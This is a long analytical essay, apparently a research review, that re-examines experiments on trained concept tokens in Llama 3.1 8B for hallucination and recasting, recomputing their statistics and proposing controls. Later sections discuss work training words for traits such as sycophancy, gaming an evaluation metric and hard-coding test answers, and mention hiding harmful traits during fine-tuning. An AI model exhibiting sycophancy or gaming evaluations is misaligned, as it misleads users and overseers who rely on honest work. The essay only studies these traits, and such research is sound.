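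Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each answer with the reference answer and labelled it "correct", "hallucinated" or "no answer". On 100 answers, its labels agreed with human labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Precision is the share of attempted answers that were correct.

| System prompt | Correct | Hallucinated | No answer | Precision |
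|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token negated | 17.6% | 21.9% | 60.5% | 44.6% |
| No instruction | 25.1% | 28.7% | 46.2% | 46.7% |
| Token asserted | 16.5% | 31.2% | 52.3% | 34.6% |
| Plain word negated | 15.5% | 19.1% | 65.4% | 44.8% |
| Plain word negated, with definitions | 17.5% | 21.6% | 60.9% | 44.8% |

Sastre and Rosá conclude that the token captures the concept from its definitions, because negating the token reduces hallucination and asserting it increases hallucination. They also point out that negation did not make the model's answers more reliable, since the model answered fewer questions but lost correct and false answers in similar proportions. They suggest that the model cannot withhold only the false answers because it is poor at predicting which ones will be false.

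Several results support this reading. A token trained only on definitions changed behaviour on a thousand quiz questions. The asserted and negated prompts differ by two words. The negated token came within half a percentage point of the full definitions on every measure, although it takes up one position in the prompt and they take up roughly two thousand. The plain word lowered hallucinations by a third, so the negated half of the test can evidently detect something that conveys the concept.

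### How large the changes are

The paper gives no margins of error, but its percentages are enough for a rough calculation. For two conditions with rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ on *n*₁ and *n*₂ answers, the difference measured in standard errors is

$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}}$$

By convention, a difference of more than about two standard errors is considered unlikely to be due to chance. The figures below are calculated from the published percentages, and Sastre and Rosá do not report them. The calculation assumes that the conditions are independent, even though the same questions appeared in all of them.

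| Change from no instruction | Token negated | Token asserted |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | −6.8 points (3.5 standard errors) | +2.5 points (1.2) |
| Correct | −7.5 points (4.1) | −8.6 points (4.8) |
| No answer | +14.3 points (6.5) | +6.1 points (2.7) |
| Precision | −2.1 points (0.6) | −12.1 points (3.9) |

The fall in hallucinated answers under negation is well supported, but the rise under assertion, taken alone, could easily be chance. The evidence that assertion has an effect in the expected direction is the drop in precision. With no instruction, the model attempted 538 questions and got 287 wrong. With the token asserted, it attempted 477 and got 312 wrong, compared with about 254 expected at the earlier error rate. The direct test of the reversal compares asserting the token with negating it, and the difference in hallucinated answers is 9.3 points, or 4.7 standard errors.

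These standard errors account only for the variation from sampling questions. All the results come from one training run, so the uncertainty about concept tokens in general is larger than the table shows.

### Abstention under both instructions

The model more often declined to answer both when told to generate hallucinations and when told not to. This fits poorly with the concept hypothesis, because a model that understood an instruction to hallucinate should presumably answer more questions, including ones it would otherwise have declined. A general disturbance does predict this result, since a strange token in the instructions may make the model answer fewer questions whatever the other words are.

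Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's safety training might explain this result, because it could make the model refuse a request to make things up even in plain English. Sastre and Rosá did not run "Generate hallucinations" with the ordinary word, so we don't know whether it does. If the ordinary word also raises abstention, the token is behaving as a word for hallucination would, and the objection no longer holds.

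The judge's categories also make the results harder to interpret. The judge is instructed to count irrelevant replies as "no answer", so some of the apparent abstentions under assertion may be cases where the model failed to follow the question. It is also instructed to count an answer as hallucinated if it contains any factual content that the reference answer does not support. Reference answers are often a single name or date, so a vector that merely made answers longer could lower measured precision if the judge applied the rule literally. The kappa of 0.88 is reassuring about the judge overall, but the paper does not state which conditions the 100 checked answers came from, and a mixed sample could hide a problem specific to the asserted token.

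An experiment on the same Llama model provides a comparison for the abstentions. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) recorded the model's internal activations on answerable and unanswerable questions from three datasets, computed the average difference for each dataset, and extracted the direction that the three differences shared. They then added that direction to the activations at one layer while the model answered new questions. Across three models, this raised abstention on answerable questions that the model had previously attempted from zero to between 78% and 100%, depending on the model and dataset. A random direction of the same strength never raised it above 13%.

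Lim and colleagues' random control allows a loose comparison with the concept token experiment. Asserting the hallucination token turned a net 61 of 538 attempted answers (11%) into abstentions, a shift that a random disturbance might also cause. Negating it turned a net 143 (27%) into abstentions, which looks like more than a random disturbance would cause. The comparison is loose because Lim and colleagues intervened in the middle of the network, used one random direction per model, and counted every answered question that became an abstention, whereas the token figures subtract abstentions that became answers.

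The same experiment also makes the output-shift hypothesis more plausible for the negated half. Llama evidently has a direction in its activations that leads it to withhold answers, and pushing the activations along it requires no concept of hallucination. When Lim and colleagues pushed along this direction and asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, the model replied that there was no record of any such person, though the answer is Cleopatra. A learned embedding that nudged the activations the same way would make the model abstain more often and so give fewer false answers, as the negated token did.

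It would not explain the other half of the results. A vector that always pushed the model towards caution should not change precision, but precision fell by 12 points under assertion. One that always pushed towards false answers would have raised them under negation too. One that damaged the model's recall would have cut precision in both conditions. No fixed effect of the vector explains all the results, so the frame words must be changing the outcome, either by themselves or by changing how the model uses the vector. The concept hypothesis requires the second. The results in the table do not rule out a combination of a token that disturbs the model and frame words that affect the outcome by themselves.

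### Different questions, same totals

The negated token and the in-prompt definitions produced nearly identical totals of correct answers, false answers and abstentions, but often on different questions. Their question-by-question agreement had a kappa of only 0.35. Given the totals, this means that the two prompts led to the same outcome on about 64% of questions, compared with 45% expected by chance, and to different outcomes on about 360 questions. With the token, the model correctly dated the founding of Virginia Commonwealth University to 1838, but with the definitions it said 1968. Asked which French pilot flew *L'Oiseau Blanc*, it correctly named Charles Nungesser with the definitions but said Antoine de Saint-Exupéry with the token.

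Sastre and Rosá take this as further support for their view that the model can't predict when it will be wrong. In their account, each instruction raises the model's general level of caution, and small differences between prompts determine which answers it withholds. That may be right, but the token and the definitions might also work in different ways and produce similar totals by coincidence.

A kappa of 0.35 can't settle this without a baseline. The natural one is the agreement between two prompts that clearly mean the same thing, such as "Do not generate hallucinations" and "Do not make things up". If these also agree at about 0.35, answers in this quiz are sensitive to wording, and the low kappa isn't evidence against the token. If they agree at 0.7, the token affects the answers in a way that a synonym would not.

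### What the tuning affects

Sastre and Rosá tuned the training settings on about ten prompts for the same behaviour and judged the answers by eye. In this check, a vector that simply made the model cautious would have looked as promising as one that conveyed the concept.

For the same reason, the near-perfect match with the definitions is somewhat weaker evidence. More training passes generally move the vector further from its starting point and may strengthen its effect, so the tuning gave the token an adjustable strength that the plain word and the definitions lacked. This makes the similar totals less surprising. The loss of precision under assertion is perhaps less affected by this problem, at least if the ten prompts were mainly about preventing hallucinations, as the paper's phrase "hallucination control" suggests.

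### How reliably models follow "do not"

The negated half of the test assumes that the model can follow negated instructions. If it often can't, even a vector that captures the concept perfectly might fail this half.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size to Llama 3.1 8B, 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word completion and told it not to use that word. The model still used the word in 5% of samples when its probability without the instruction was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was 0.8 or more. In most failures the instruction lowered the word's probability too little, but in 27% of them it raised the probability, apparently because naming the word primed the model to say it. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, report a similar rebound immediately after an instruction not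 to mention something, which became stronger when longer or related text followed.

It seems normal for a weaker trace of a forbidden idea to remain. According to *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), a concept that a model is told to suppress can still be read from its internal states, less clearly than a concept the prompt only mentions but far more clearly than one it leaves out. The model can still comply with the instruction. *Don't Say It!* (2026) had models play Taboo, in which the player describes a word without using any of a list of related words. Without the list, models avoided the forbidden words only about 25% to 34% of the time, and giving them the list substantially reduced the violations.

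Newer and larger models still have the problem to some extent. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested several wordings of one requirement on models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Told to answer in exactly *N* words, eleven models complied 49.5% of the time. Compliance fell to 39.0% with "Do not use more or fewer than *N* words" and to 28.9% with "Avoid using any number of words other than *N*". But "Do not fail to answer using exactly *N* words" did as well as the plain request, at 50.1%. In another comparison, of nine models, an affirmative sentence with the number at the end reduced compliance by 18 points, almost as much as the "avoid" wording did. So the difference between an asserted and a negated prompt may come partly from length and word order as well as from the negation.

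A further difficulty is that a learned embedding's training texts may never have used it in a negated sentence. Hewitt and colleagues found that negating a neologism worked better after training on several wordings, some of them negated, than after training on one. The scores were 89% to 91% with several wordings, compared with 76% with one.

The plain-word condition removes much of the worry, because Llama did change its behaviour when told not to generate hallucinations. This doesn't show that Llama processed the "not", since the word "hallucinations" suggests unreliable machines and might make a model cautious in any system prompt that contains it. Most of these studies also forbid a specific word, which a model can detect when it is about to write it. A false answer has no particular word to detect, which may be why even the plain word failed to improve precision.

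### Runs that would decide between the explanations

The cheapest step needs no new training. All the conditions used the same questions, so one can compare them in pairs. Let *b* be the number of questions on which the model hallucinated only with the token asserted, and *c* the number on which it did so only with no instruction. McNemar's test for paired data looks at just these questions:

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

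The published totals show that *b* − *c* is 25, but they don't give *b* + *c*, the number of questions that changed status. If the two conditions were independent, *b* + *c* would be about 420, which gives the 1.2 standard errors above. If it were only 160, the same rise would be about two standard errors. Sastre and Rosá have released their code and data, and the model's answers involve no random sampling, so anyone could regenerate whatever the release lacks. The same data would show how many abstentions under assertion are real refusals to guess and how many are irrelevant replies.

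The next conditions need only a change of prompt. "Generate hallucinations" would test whether the ordinary word lowers precision and raises abstention as the asserted token does. "Generate blickets" and "Do not generate blickets" would measure how much the frame words contribute. Because wording matters so much in Zhan and colleagues' results, it would be wise to use several versions of each frame, matched for length and token position.

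The comparison vectors should be tested in the same frames. Such controls are practical. In their work on hiding harmful traits, Africa and Holmes repeated the whole procedure with a token that kept its untrained starting row and, on some tasks, with one that had a random row of typical length. On one model, fine-tuning with the trained token weakened a habit they wanted to keep, while fine-tuning with the untrained token did not, so they could trace the loss to the token's training. For the hallucination token, the strictest control would be a plagiarism token tuned on the same ten prompts.

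Testing the token on different questions would also help. No instruction made the model withhold false answers selectively on HotpotQA, so that quiz can't distinguish a token that means hallucination from one that means caution. Llama may be better at noticing that a question has a false premise or lacks necessary information. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that a system prompt describing such cases increased abstention without significantly reducing answers to questions that should be answered. If "Do not generate hallucinations" is similarly selective on those questions, a token that means hallucination should be too, but a vector that only makes the model cautious should not.

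Sample size matters more for these comparisons than it did for the original ones, because Δ is a difference between differences. With 1,000 questions, its standard error is about 2.8 points, again treating conditions as independent. If the frame words account for half of the 9.3 points, the remainder would be only 1.7 standard errors from zero, and the experiment would be inconclusive. Using all 7,405 questions in HotpotQA's validation set would reduce the standard error to about one point.

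## Whether the behaviour appears only where the concept applies: the recasting experiment

The quiz questions could not show whether the hallucination token acts selectively. Recasting is a better concept for testing this because it clearly applies only when a sentence contains an error. A token that captures the concept, including this condition, should make the model restate faulty answers and leave correct ones alone. If the token only makes restatements more likely, the model should also restate correct answers more often.

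Sastre and Rosá tested their recasting token on both kinds of answer. They interpreted the results mainly as a second case of the reversal they had found with hallucination, but their figures are also detailed enough to check whether the behaviour appears only where the concept applies.

### Replies to 306 pupils' answers

The eight training definitions partly overlap and together contain the word "recasting" 64 times. The test answers came from an English exam in Uruguay that asked beginners aged 9 to 11 to describe a picture of a girl riding a bicycle. Gemini 2.5 Pro split 63 of these descriptions into short pieces, left the errors in, and wrote a matching question for each piece. After removing near-duplicates and editing question-answer pairs that didn't match, Sastre and Rosá had 306 answers, 215 of them with at least one error. Two annotators independently marked the first 70 answers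 for errors and disagreed on only two.

The model played a tutor talking with a Spanish-speaking learner. All five system prompts asked for clear language at the learner's level and brief follow-up questions, and one added nothing else. Three added "Use the ___ technique exclusively to correct mistakes". One of these had the token in the blank, and the other two had the plain word "recasting", one of them with all eight definitions at the start of the prompt. The last prompt added "Do not use the ___ technique to correct mistakes", with the token in the blank.

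Human annotators classified every reply as a recast, an explicit correction or no correction. A recast repeats the pupil's answer without its errors and adds no new information. An explicit correction draws attention to the error, as in "You mean 'he doesn't like finishing.'" Everything else is no correction. Two annotators agreed at a kappa of 0.83 on 70 replies to the asserted token. The paper's account of the annotation does not mention hiding the prompt from the annotators, and some cases call for judgement. For example, the guidelines count "She's slender" as a recast of "she slim".

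| System prompt | Faulty: recast | Faulty: explicit | Faulty: none | Correct: recast | Correct: explicit | Correct: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token asserted | 62.3% | 26.0% | 11.6% | 40.7% | 13.2% | 46.2% |
| No instruction | 23.3% | 23.7% | 53.0% | 7.7% | 0.0% | 92.3% |
| Token negated | 20.5% | 7.9% | 71.6% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 97.8% |
| Plain word asserted | 16.7% | 78.1% | 5.1% | 41.8% | 28.6% | 29.7% |
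| Plain word asserted, with definitions | 94.0% | 5.6% | 0.5% | 82.4% | 7.7% | 9.9% |

Sastre and Rosá point out that the prompt with the token led to the fewest needless corrections of the three that ask for recasting. They also counted follow-up questions for two of the prompts. The tutor asked one in 98% of replies with the token and 63% with the definitions. When a pupil correctly answered "she's 14 years old", the tutor replied only "She's fourteen years old" with the definitions. With the token, it replied "That's a young age. Do you think she's in high school?"

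This is a good reason to use the token in a real tutor, but a weaker reason to believe the concept hypothesis. Whatever the token means, eight paragraphs about recasting might make the model less likely to follow a short request for questions. The plain-word prompt is as short as the token prompt, so its rate of follow-up questions would help to separate the two explanations, but Sastre and Rosá did not count follow-up questions for that prompt.

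### Sensitivity and bias

Asserting the token raised recasts of faulty answers from 50 to 134 out of 215, and "recasts" of correct answers from 7 to 37 out of 91. These figures don't make it obvious whether the targeting is good or bad, because a tutor who restates more of everything will also restate more faulty answers.

Psychologists deal with this problem using signal detection theory, which separates how well someone tells two kinds of case apart (sensitivity) from how readily they respond (bias). Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the example of studies in which instructions about the meaning of reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict, but not their ability to distinguish guilty from innocent defendants. A system prompt might affect a tutor in the same way.

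The theory supposes that each case produces some amount of evidence, which is higher on average when a response is due, and that the person responds when the evidence exceeds a threshold. For the tutor, the hit rate *H* is the share of faulty answers it recasts, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of correct answers it recasts. The measures are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

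where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, *d*′, is the distance between the average evidence for the two kinds of case, in standard deviations. It is 0 for a tutor that recasts both kinds of answer equally often, and 1 for one that recasts, say, 69% of faulty answers and 31% of correct ones. Bias, *c*, is positive for a reluctant tutor and negative for an eager one.

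Sastre and Rosá do not calculate these measures, but they follow from the published percentages. With the token asserted,

$$d' = z(0.623) - z(0.407) = 0.314 - (-0.236) \approx 0.55$$

With no instruction,

$$d' = z(0.233) - z(0.077) = -0.730 - (-1.426) \approx 0.70$$

The difference of 0.15 is well within sampling error (its standard error is about 0.27), while bias fell from 1.08 to −0.04. The token prompt made recasting much more frequent, with no sign of better targeting.

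If the tutor without instructions, which had a *d*′ of 0.70, had only become more willing to recast, it would have recast 68% of faulty answers by the point where it recast 41% of correct ones. With the token, the tutor recast 62% of faulty answers.

The same calculation for all five prompts, and for corrections of either kind, gives the following.

| System prompt | Recasts: *d*′ | Recasts: *c* | Any correction: *d*′ | Any correction: *c* |
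|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token asserted | 0.55 | −0.04 | 1.10 | −0.65 |
| No instruction | 0.70 | 1.08 | 1.35 | 0.75 |
| Token negated | 1.19 | 1.42 | 1.44 | 1.29 |
| Plain word asserted | −0.76 | 0.59 | 1.10 | −1.08 |
| Plain word asserted, with definitions | 0.62 | −1.24 | 1.31 | −1.94 |

When corrections of both kinds are counted together, sensitivity stays between 1.1 and 1.4 under every prompt, while bias ranges from strong reluctance to correct to strong eagerness. For recasts alone, sensitivity is negative under the plain word because the tutor corrected most faulty answers explicitly and had few left to recast, not because it confused faulty and correct answers. The high value under negation is based on two recasts of correct answers. One more would have lowered it to 1.0, and one fewer would have raised it to 1.5.

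### How firm the calculation is

The token looks better on a simpler measure, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. It scores 21.7 percentage points, against 15.6 with no instruction. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that this measure still mixes sensitivity with bias. The apparent gain of 6 points is also only 0.8 standard errors.

But *d*′ is independent of bias only if the evidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both kinds of case, and yes-or-no data can't show whether it does. The assumption matters here because the prompts differ so much in bias. One could avoid the assumption by drawing ten replies to each answer at random instead of one, and treating the number of recasts among the ten as a rating. Plotting hits against false alarms for every possible cut-off gives a curve, and the area under it measures sensitivity without assuming equal spreads.

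The sample of 91 correct answers is also small for this purpose. A 95% interval for the token's effect on *d*′ runs from about −0.7 to +0.4, so a modest improvement in targeting remains possible. Reliably detecting a true improvement of 0.25 would take roughly nine times as many answers. The effective sample may be even smaller, since all the answers were written by 63 children and are about the same picture.

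Faulty and correct answers may differ in more than their errors. Long answers probably contain more mistakes, so a tutor that restated answers because they were long would seem to be responding to errors. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this kind of problem in its questions about tools by changing only the situation. A humidifier is a wise choice in a very dry room and a bad one in a dangerously wet room, and the model needs the same knowledge of humidifiers for both. The recasting experiment could change only the error by pairing every faulty answer with its corrected version, such as "she like reading" with "she likes reading". This would also raise the number of correct answers from 91 to over 200 without any new pupils.

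### Pushes that change only the bias

Dong and colleagues found that a model's bias towards acting can change independently of its sensitivity. They identified a direction in each model's activations that separated "yes" from "no" answers to questions about whether to call a software tool, then added that direction while the model was deciding. In a version of Mistral-Small-24B, this raised the rate of tool calls from 37% to 55%, but accuracy fell by three points. They also trained four models to imitate their own steered copies. All four became more ready to act, with no significant change in sensitivity. Training on the correct answers did raise sensitivity, but the gain did not carry over to other benchmarks.

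So a fixed change to a model's internal state can make an action more common without making the model better at choosing when to take it, which is what the output-shift hypothesis predicts for the recasting token. The comparison is only suggestive, because Dong and colleagues intervened in the middle of the network, whereas a learned embedding passes through every layer and can interact with the pupil's answer.

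### Whether the model sets the limit

The definitions in the prompt produced a *d*′ of 0.62, practically the same as the token. They describe recasting at length in ordinary English, yet the model still restated 82% of the correct answers. A token that captured everything in the definitions would probably have done no better. The token's failure to improve targeting is therefore about as likely if the concept hypothesis is true as if it is false, so it is only slight evidence against the hypothesis. For the same reason, the experiment does not support the claim that the token captured *when* to recast.

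One possible explanation is that the model can't reliably distinguish answers with errors from those without. Language models tend to over-correct, and *Encode Errors* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B did so in tests on written grammar, especially in Romanian. Choosing more suitable examples for the prompt reduced its needless corrections in Romanian from 1,603 to 1,153, while it found slightly more of the real errors. The over-correction supports this explanation, but the improvement shows that the limit isn't fixed, because the right input can make the model's corrections more accurate.

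The tutor is also more sensitive to errors than its recasts alone suggest. With no instruction, it corrected 47% of faulty answers in some way and 8% of correct ones, for a *d*′ of 1.35. Asking Llama whether each of the 306 answers contains a mistake would give an upper reference point. If its *d*′ on that question were 2.5, poor knowledge of grammar could not explain why it recast so indiscriminately.

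The definitions may be partly responsible for the false alarms. The two published samples describe recasting as the re-expression of a learner's meaning "with corrected form", and as the smallest adjustment that brings a sentence closer to the norm. A reader can infer that a correct sentence needs no adjustment, but neither sample states what a teacher should do with one. If the other six are similar, the training text contained little from which the token could learn that recasting applies only to sentences that need correction. Sastre and Rosá leave the match between behaviour and the conditions in the definitions to future work. A simple test would add a few sentences about leaving correct answers alone, train a second token on the longer text, and check whether false alarms fall, both with the new token and with the new definitions in the prompt.

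### Recasting and echoing

The false alarms may also be less strange than they look, because teachers often repeat a pupil's words even when they are correct. Lyster analysed recordings of 27 lessons in four primary-school immersion classrooms, where pupils learn through a second language. The teachers produced 377 recasts, but even more often they repeated pupils' words without correcting anything. Both kinds of reply served the same conversational functions, in the same proportions.

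Under Sastre and Rosá's guidelines, an echo of a correct answer counts as a recast because it repeats the answer, contains no errors and adds nothing new. Researchers on language teaching do not entirely agree on what counts as a recast. Burrill, in *How Useful are Recasts?*, defines recasting as reformulating an *incorrect* utterance, which would exclude such an echo. According to *Reexamining the Role of Recasts in Second Language Acquisition* (2006), recasts take many forms, not all of them corrective, which makes the term hard to define.

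Ordinary echoing can't account for the whole result, though, because the tutor echoed only 8% of correct answers without instructions, compared with 41% with the token prompt. This is what we would expect if the token conveyed the form of a recast, which is to restate the pupil's sentence in good English, but not when to use one. The concept hypothesis requires the token to capture only some aspects of the concept, so this result could still support it, provided that the token is responsible rather than the rest of the prompt.

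### What the token adds to the plain word

The best evidence that the token has an effect comes from comparing it with the plain word in the same sentence. Told to "use the recasting technique exclusively to correct mistakes", the tutor corrected 95% of faulty answers, but it recast only 17% and corrected the other 78% explicitly. With the token in place of the word, it recast 62% and explicitly corrected 26%. The difference in recasts is about 11 standard errors, and the surrounding words can't explain it because they were the same in both prompts.

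Llama apparently does not associate the word "recasting" strongly with the teaching technique, at least in this prompt. But it can perform the technique, since it recast 94% of faulty answers when given the definitions. The token therefore conveys something about the implicit style of recasting that the name does not. This complicates the idea that a concept token substitutes for the concept's ordinary name. If the token selects something the model already had, it is more likely a general pattern such as "rephrase this gently" than the meaning of the English word.

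The vector might carry only a style. The definitions use phrases such as "natural, conversational tone" and "unobtrusive modeling". A vector that made the tutor more conversational would also make it comment on grammar less often, and some corrections would then become recasts. One could test this by training a token on definitions of another gentle technique, such as elicitation, in which the teacher prompts pupils to find the correct form themselves. If the elicitation token also made the tutor recast 62% of faulty answers, the tone of the definitions would be enough to explain the result.

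### What negation removed

Sastre and Rosá report that recasting dropped when they negated the token. But on faulty answers, the number of replies with recasts fell only from 50 to 44 (0.7 standard errors), while the number with explicit corrections fell from 51 to 17 (4.6 standard errors). If the token meant recasting, negating it should mainly have removed recasts. A tutor told not to recast could still say "You mean 'she likes'", and might do so more often. Instead, the tutor largely stopped making explicit corrections, as if the instruction had been "Do not … correct mistakes".

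With no instruction, half of the tutor's corrections of faulty answers were recasts. The share was 71% with the token asserted and 72% with it negated. The word "not" changed how often the tutor corrected pupils but not how gently. This pattern would occur if the vector always pushed towards a gentle style and the frame words determined the number of corrections. Such a vector would fit the output-shift hypothesis.

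A competing explanation is that any ban on correcting mistakes, with or without the vector, would remove explicit corrections first. The ban most obviously covers those replies, while a restatement can pass for ordinary conversation. Sastre and Rosá's data can't separate the two explanations, since every prompt that prohibited something also contained the token.

### A nonsense word in the same frame

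The comparison between the asserted token and no instruction has a similar problem, because only the asserted prompt mentions correcting mistakes. Corrections of faulty answers rose from 47% to 88% with the token and to 95% with the plain word, which suggests that much of the increase came from the words around the blank. The same words could explain some of the false alarms, because an instruction to correct mistakes implies that there are mistakes.

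Another complication is that "exclusively" is ambiguous in the prompt "Use the ___ technique exclusively to correct mistakes". It might mean that the tutor should correct mistakes with no other technique, which would discourage explicit corrections. It might also mean that the tutor should use the technique only for mistakes, in which case the prompt itself states when the technique applies. If the tutor had left correct answers alone, the prompt's wording could therefore have been part of the reason. The negated prompt also omits "exclusively", so the two token prompts differ by more than a negation.

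Putting a nonsense word in the blank, as in "Use the blicket technique exclusively to correct mistakes", would show what the frame does by itself. The result on faulty answers could plausibly come out in several ways:

- If the tutor recast about 62% and corrected explicitly in about 26%, the trained token would add nothing. The plain word would be the odd one out, pushing the tutor towards explicit correction.
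- If it recast about 17% and corrected explicitly in about 78%, the plain word would be working like nonsense, and the token would deserve credit for the shift to an implicit style.
- If it stayed near 23% and 24%, the frame would do little without a meaningful term, and the token would be responsible for the extra corrections as well as their style.

The second outcome seems most likely. A model given "correct mistakes" next to a term it doesn't know will probably just correct the mistakes, as the tutor did with "recasting". In that case, the control would account for most of the token's effect on the number of corrections, but not for its effect on style.

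The negated prompt should also be tested with the nonsense word. If "Do not use the blicket technique to correct mistakes" also removed explicit corrections and barely changed the rate of recasts, the steady 71% and 72% would no longer be evidence that the embedding has a fixed effect. All these tests need only 612 more replies from an 8-billion-parameter model and someone to label them.

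## Recognising examples of the concept and producing them

The recasting experiment measured what the tutor did, but it did not test whether the model could use the token to spot a recast in someone else's reply. A teacher who knows what recasting is can both recast and recognise when others do it. Similarly, Mancoridis and colleagues expect that anyone who understands what a haiku is should be able to write haikus on any subject and tell haikus from other poems.

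Testing recognition is useful because a vector that only shifts outputs should fail at it. Suppose the model reads a reply and then the question "Does this reply contain ___?", with the learned embedding in the blank. If the vector only makes certain outputs more likely, its effect on the answer is the same whatever the reply was:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{No})} = a(\text{reply}) + b(e)$$

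Here *a* depends only on the reply and *b* only on the vector. A larger *b* makes the model answer "Yes" more often for recasts and other replies alike. The model can pick out the recasts only if the vector's effect on its answer depends on the reply, so it must be detecting something in the reply that is associated with the token.

A model may be better at recognising examples of a concept than at producing them, just as most people can recognise a friend's face but can't draw it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a similar gap in language models. They fine-tuned eight open models on statements of invented facts, such as that a made-up drug cures a made-up disease. They then asked the models either to supply the fact or to judge a candidate answer. The training had included neither kind of question. In all four model families, the models could judge answers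 accurately before they could supply them accurately. At some stages, a model could verify facts well above chance while supplying almost none.

Davidson and colleagues trained all the weights, and used facts instead of behaviours, so their experiment is only loosely comparable to training a single vector. But if recognition normally comes before production, a word that lets the model recognise examples but not produce them may just be weakly learned. If the model can produce examples but not recognise them, there is more reason to doubt that the embedding captures the concept, and the output-shift hypothesis predicts this pattern.

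### Scoring recognition

The usual score is the AUC, the area under the curve of hits against false alarms. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen text with the trait gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text without it, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(s^+ = s^-)$$

For the question above, *s* is the probability the model gives to "Yes". Perfect separation gives an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. Under the assumptions behind *d*′, an AUC of 0.80 corresponds to a *d*′ of about 1.2, which is close to the tutor's sensitivity to errors when corrections of both kinds count.

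Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, a constant push towards "Yes" leaves it unchanged. A pure output shift would therefore give the same AUC as the untrained starting word, and that AUC may not be exactly 0.5. For example, a model that tends to answer "Yes" about any odd text might separate reckless advice from careful advice a little when asked "Does this contain thing?", even before the embedding is trained.

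Africa and Holmes used a second score, comparison consistency. The model sees two answers to one request and chooses which contains more of the trait, then chooses again with the order reversed. Consistency is the share of pairs for which it picks the same answer both times. A model that always picks the first answer scores 0, and one that picks at random scores 0.5 on average. The score does not depend on whether the choice is right, so a model that always chose the longer answer would score 1.

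### A sweep of 96 runs

Africa and Holmes made 96 runs to decide how to train their words. They used two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, and three concepts, including sycophancy and risky financial advice. They tested each word on pairs of answers held out from its training. A word passed if it reached an AUC of 0.80 and a consistency of 0.60.

They trained the first group of words on four of their types of question about examples (naming, recognition, comparison and removal). Three training seeds for each model and concept gave 18 runs, of which 17 passed. The other run, for a sycophancy word on the smaller model, narrowly failed on consistency, scoring 0.55.

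They also trained words on the same pairs through the directive "Give me a ___ answer", as Hewitt and colleagues do. These words failed in 11 of 12 cells. The cells apparently cover two models, two concepts and three versions of the loss, with risky financial advice left out because it did not fit the directive form. Words trained only on chains of reasoning about the trait failed in every case.

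This looks bad for directive-trained words, the most common kind of neologism. Such words do produce behaviour. On Gemma 3 4B, the flattery word that Hewitt and colleagues trained closed 103% of the gap between the model's default answers and the flattering training answers. If the same kind of word can't help a model recognise flattery, it fits the suspicious pattern of production without recognition.

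But these results come from different words on different models. The sweep scored only recognition and comparison, so it does not show whether the directive-trained words could make the small Qwen models sycophantic. Missing either threshold was also enough for a word to fail, so some of the 11 words that failed may have scored above chance.

The learning rate may also have favoured the questions. The directive runs apparently kept the rate from the question recipe, which worked well for the questions, but directive-trained words might have needed a different one. At a rate ten times lower, even question-trained words fell below the consistency bar in three of six cells.

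### The words on larger models

For their main experiments, Africa and Holmes used versions of Qwen3.6, Gemma 4 and OLMo 3.1 with 27 to 32 billion parameters. The traits included reckless advice about extreme sports or money, gaming an evaluation metric, and harassment. The final recipe added description questions and the directive itself, making six forms in all, with recognition questions counted double. The training of these words therefore did include producing the trait.

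Every word except those for harassment reached an accuracy between 0.93 and 1.00 on recognition and comparison. These figures come from a development set and were taken at each word's best point, so they are probably slightly optimistic.

Scores on naming, where the model has to produce the new token itself, were lower and more varied. On Qwen and OLMo, the words for reckless sports advice, reckless financial advice and hard-coded test answers scored between 0.69 and 1.00. Gemma's sports and finance words scored between 0.44 and 0.65. The words for gaming a metric scored between 0.40 and 0.65, and the harassment words scored 0.44 on every model. If half the test answers lacked the trait, a model that never used the new token could score up to about 0.5, so the lowest scores may mean that the model hardly ever named the trait.

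A model's failure to name the trait is weaker evidence against the learned embedding than it seems, because the model also needs the second trained vector, on the output side, to write the token. A model with a good input vector and a poor output vector would recognise the trait but fail to name it.

The high recognition scores are hard to reconcile with a pure output shift if the untrained word "thing", from which training started, scores near chance on the same questions. But the scores don't show which distinction the trained token marks. Each test pair contains a reckless answer and a safe answer to the same request, so the topic can't give the answer away. However, a token that meant "bad advice", or just "wrong", would separate the pairs as well as one that meant recklessness. The models' one-word descriptions of the sports token don't resolve this either, since they ranged from partly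 right to unrelated.

The choice of negative examples therefore matters a great deal. Davidson and colleagues make the same point about facts, since a model can more easily reject "Banana" than "London" as the capital of France. For the sports token, a harder test would include answers that are bad in other ways, such as rude but safe advice, or careful advice with a wrong date. If the model answers "Yes" to those as well, the token marks something broader than recklessness.

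### Harassment and register

Each harassment pair consisted of a toxic reply to a post on Change My View, a Reddit forum for arguments, and a civil rewrite of that reply by another language model. The replies differed in register as well as toxicity, since one was a hostile forum comment and the other was polished prose. Africa and Holmes think the harassment words never separated toxicity from register, and cite the poor naming scores as a sign of this.

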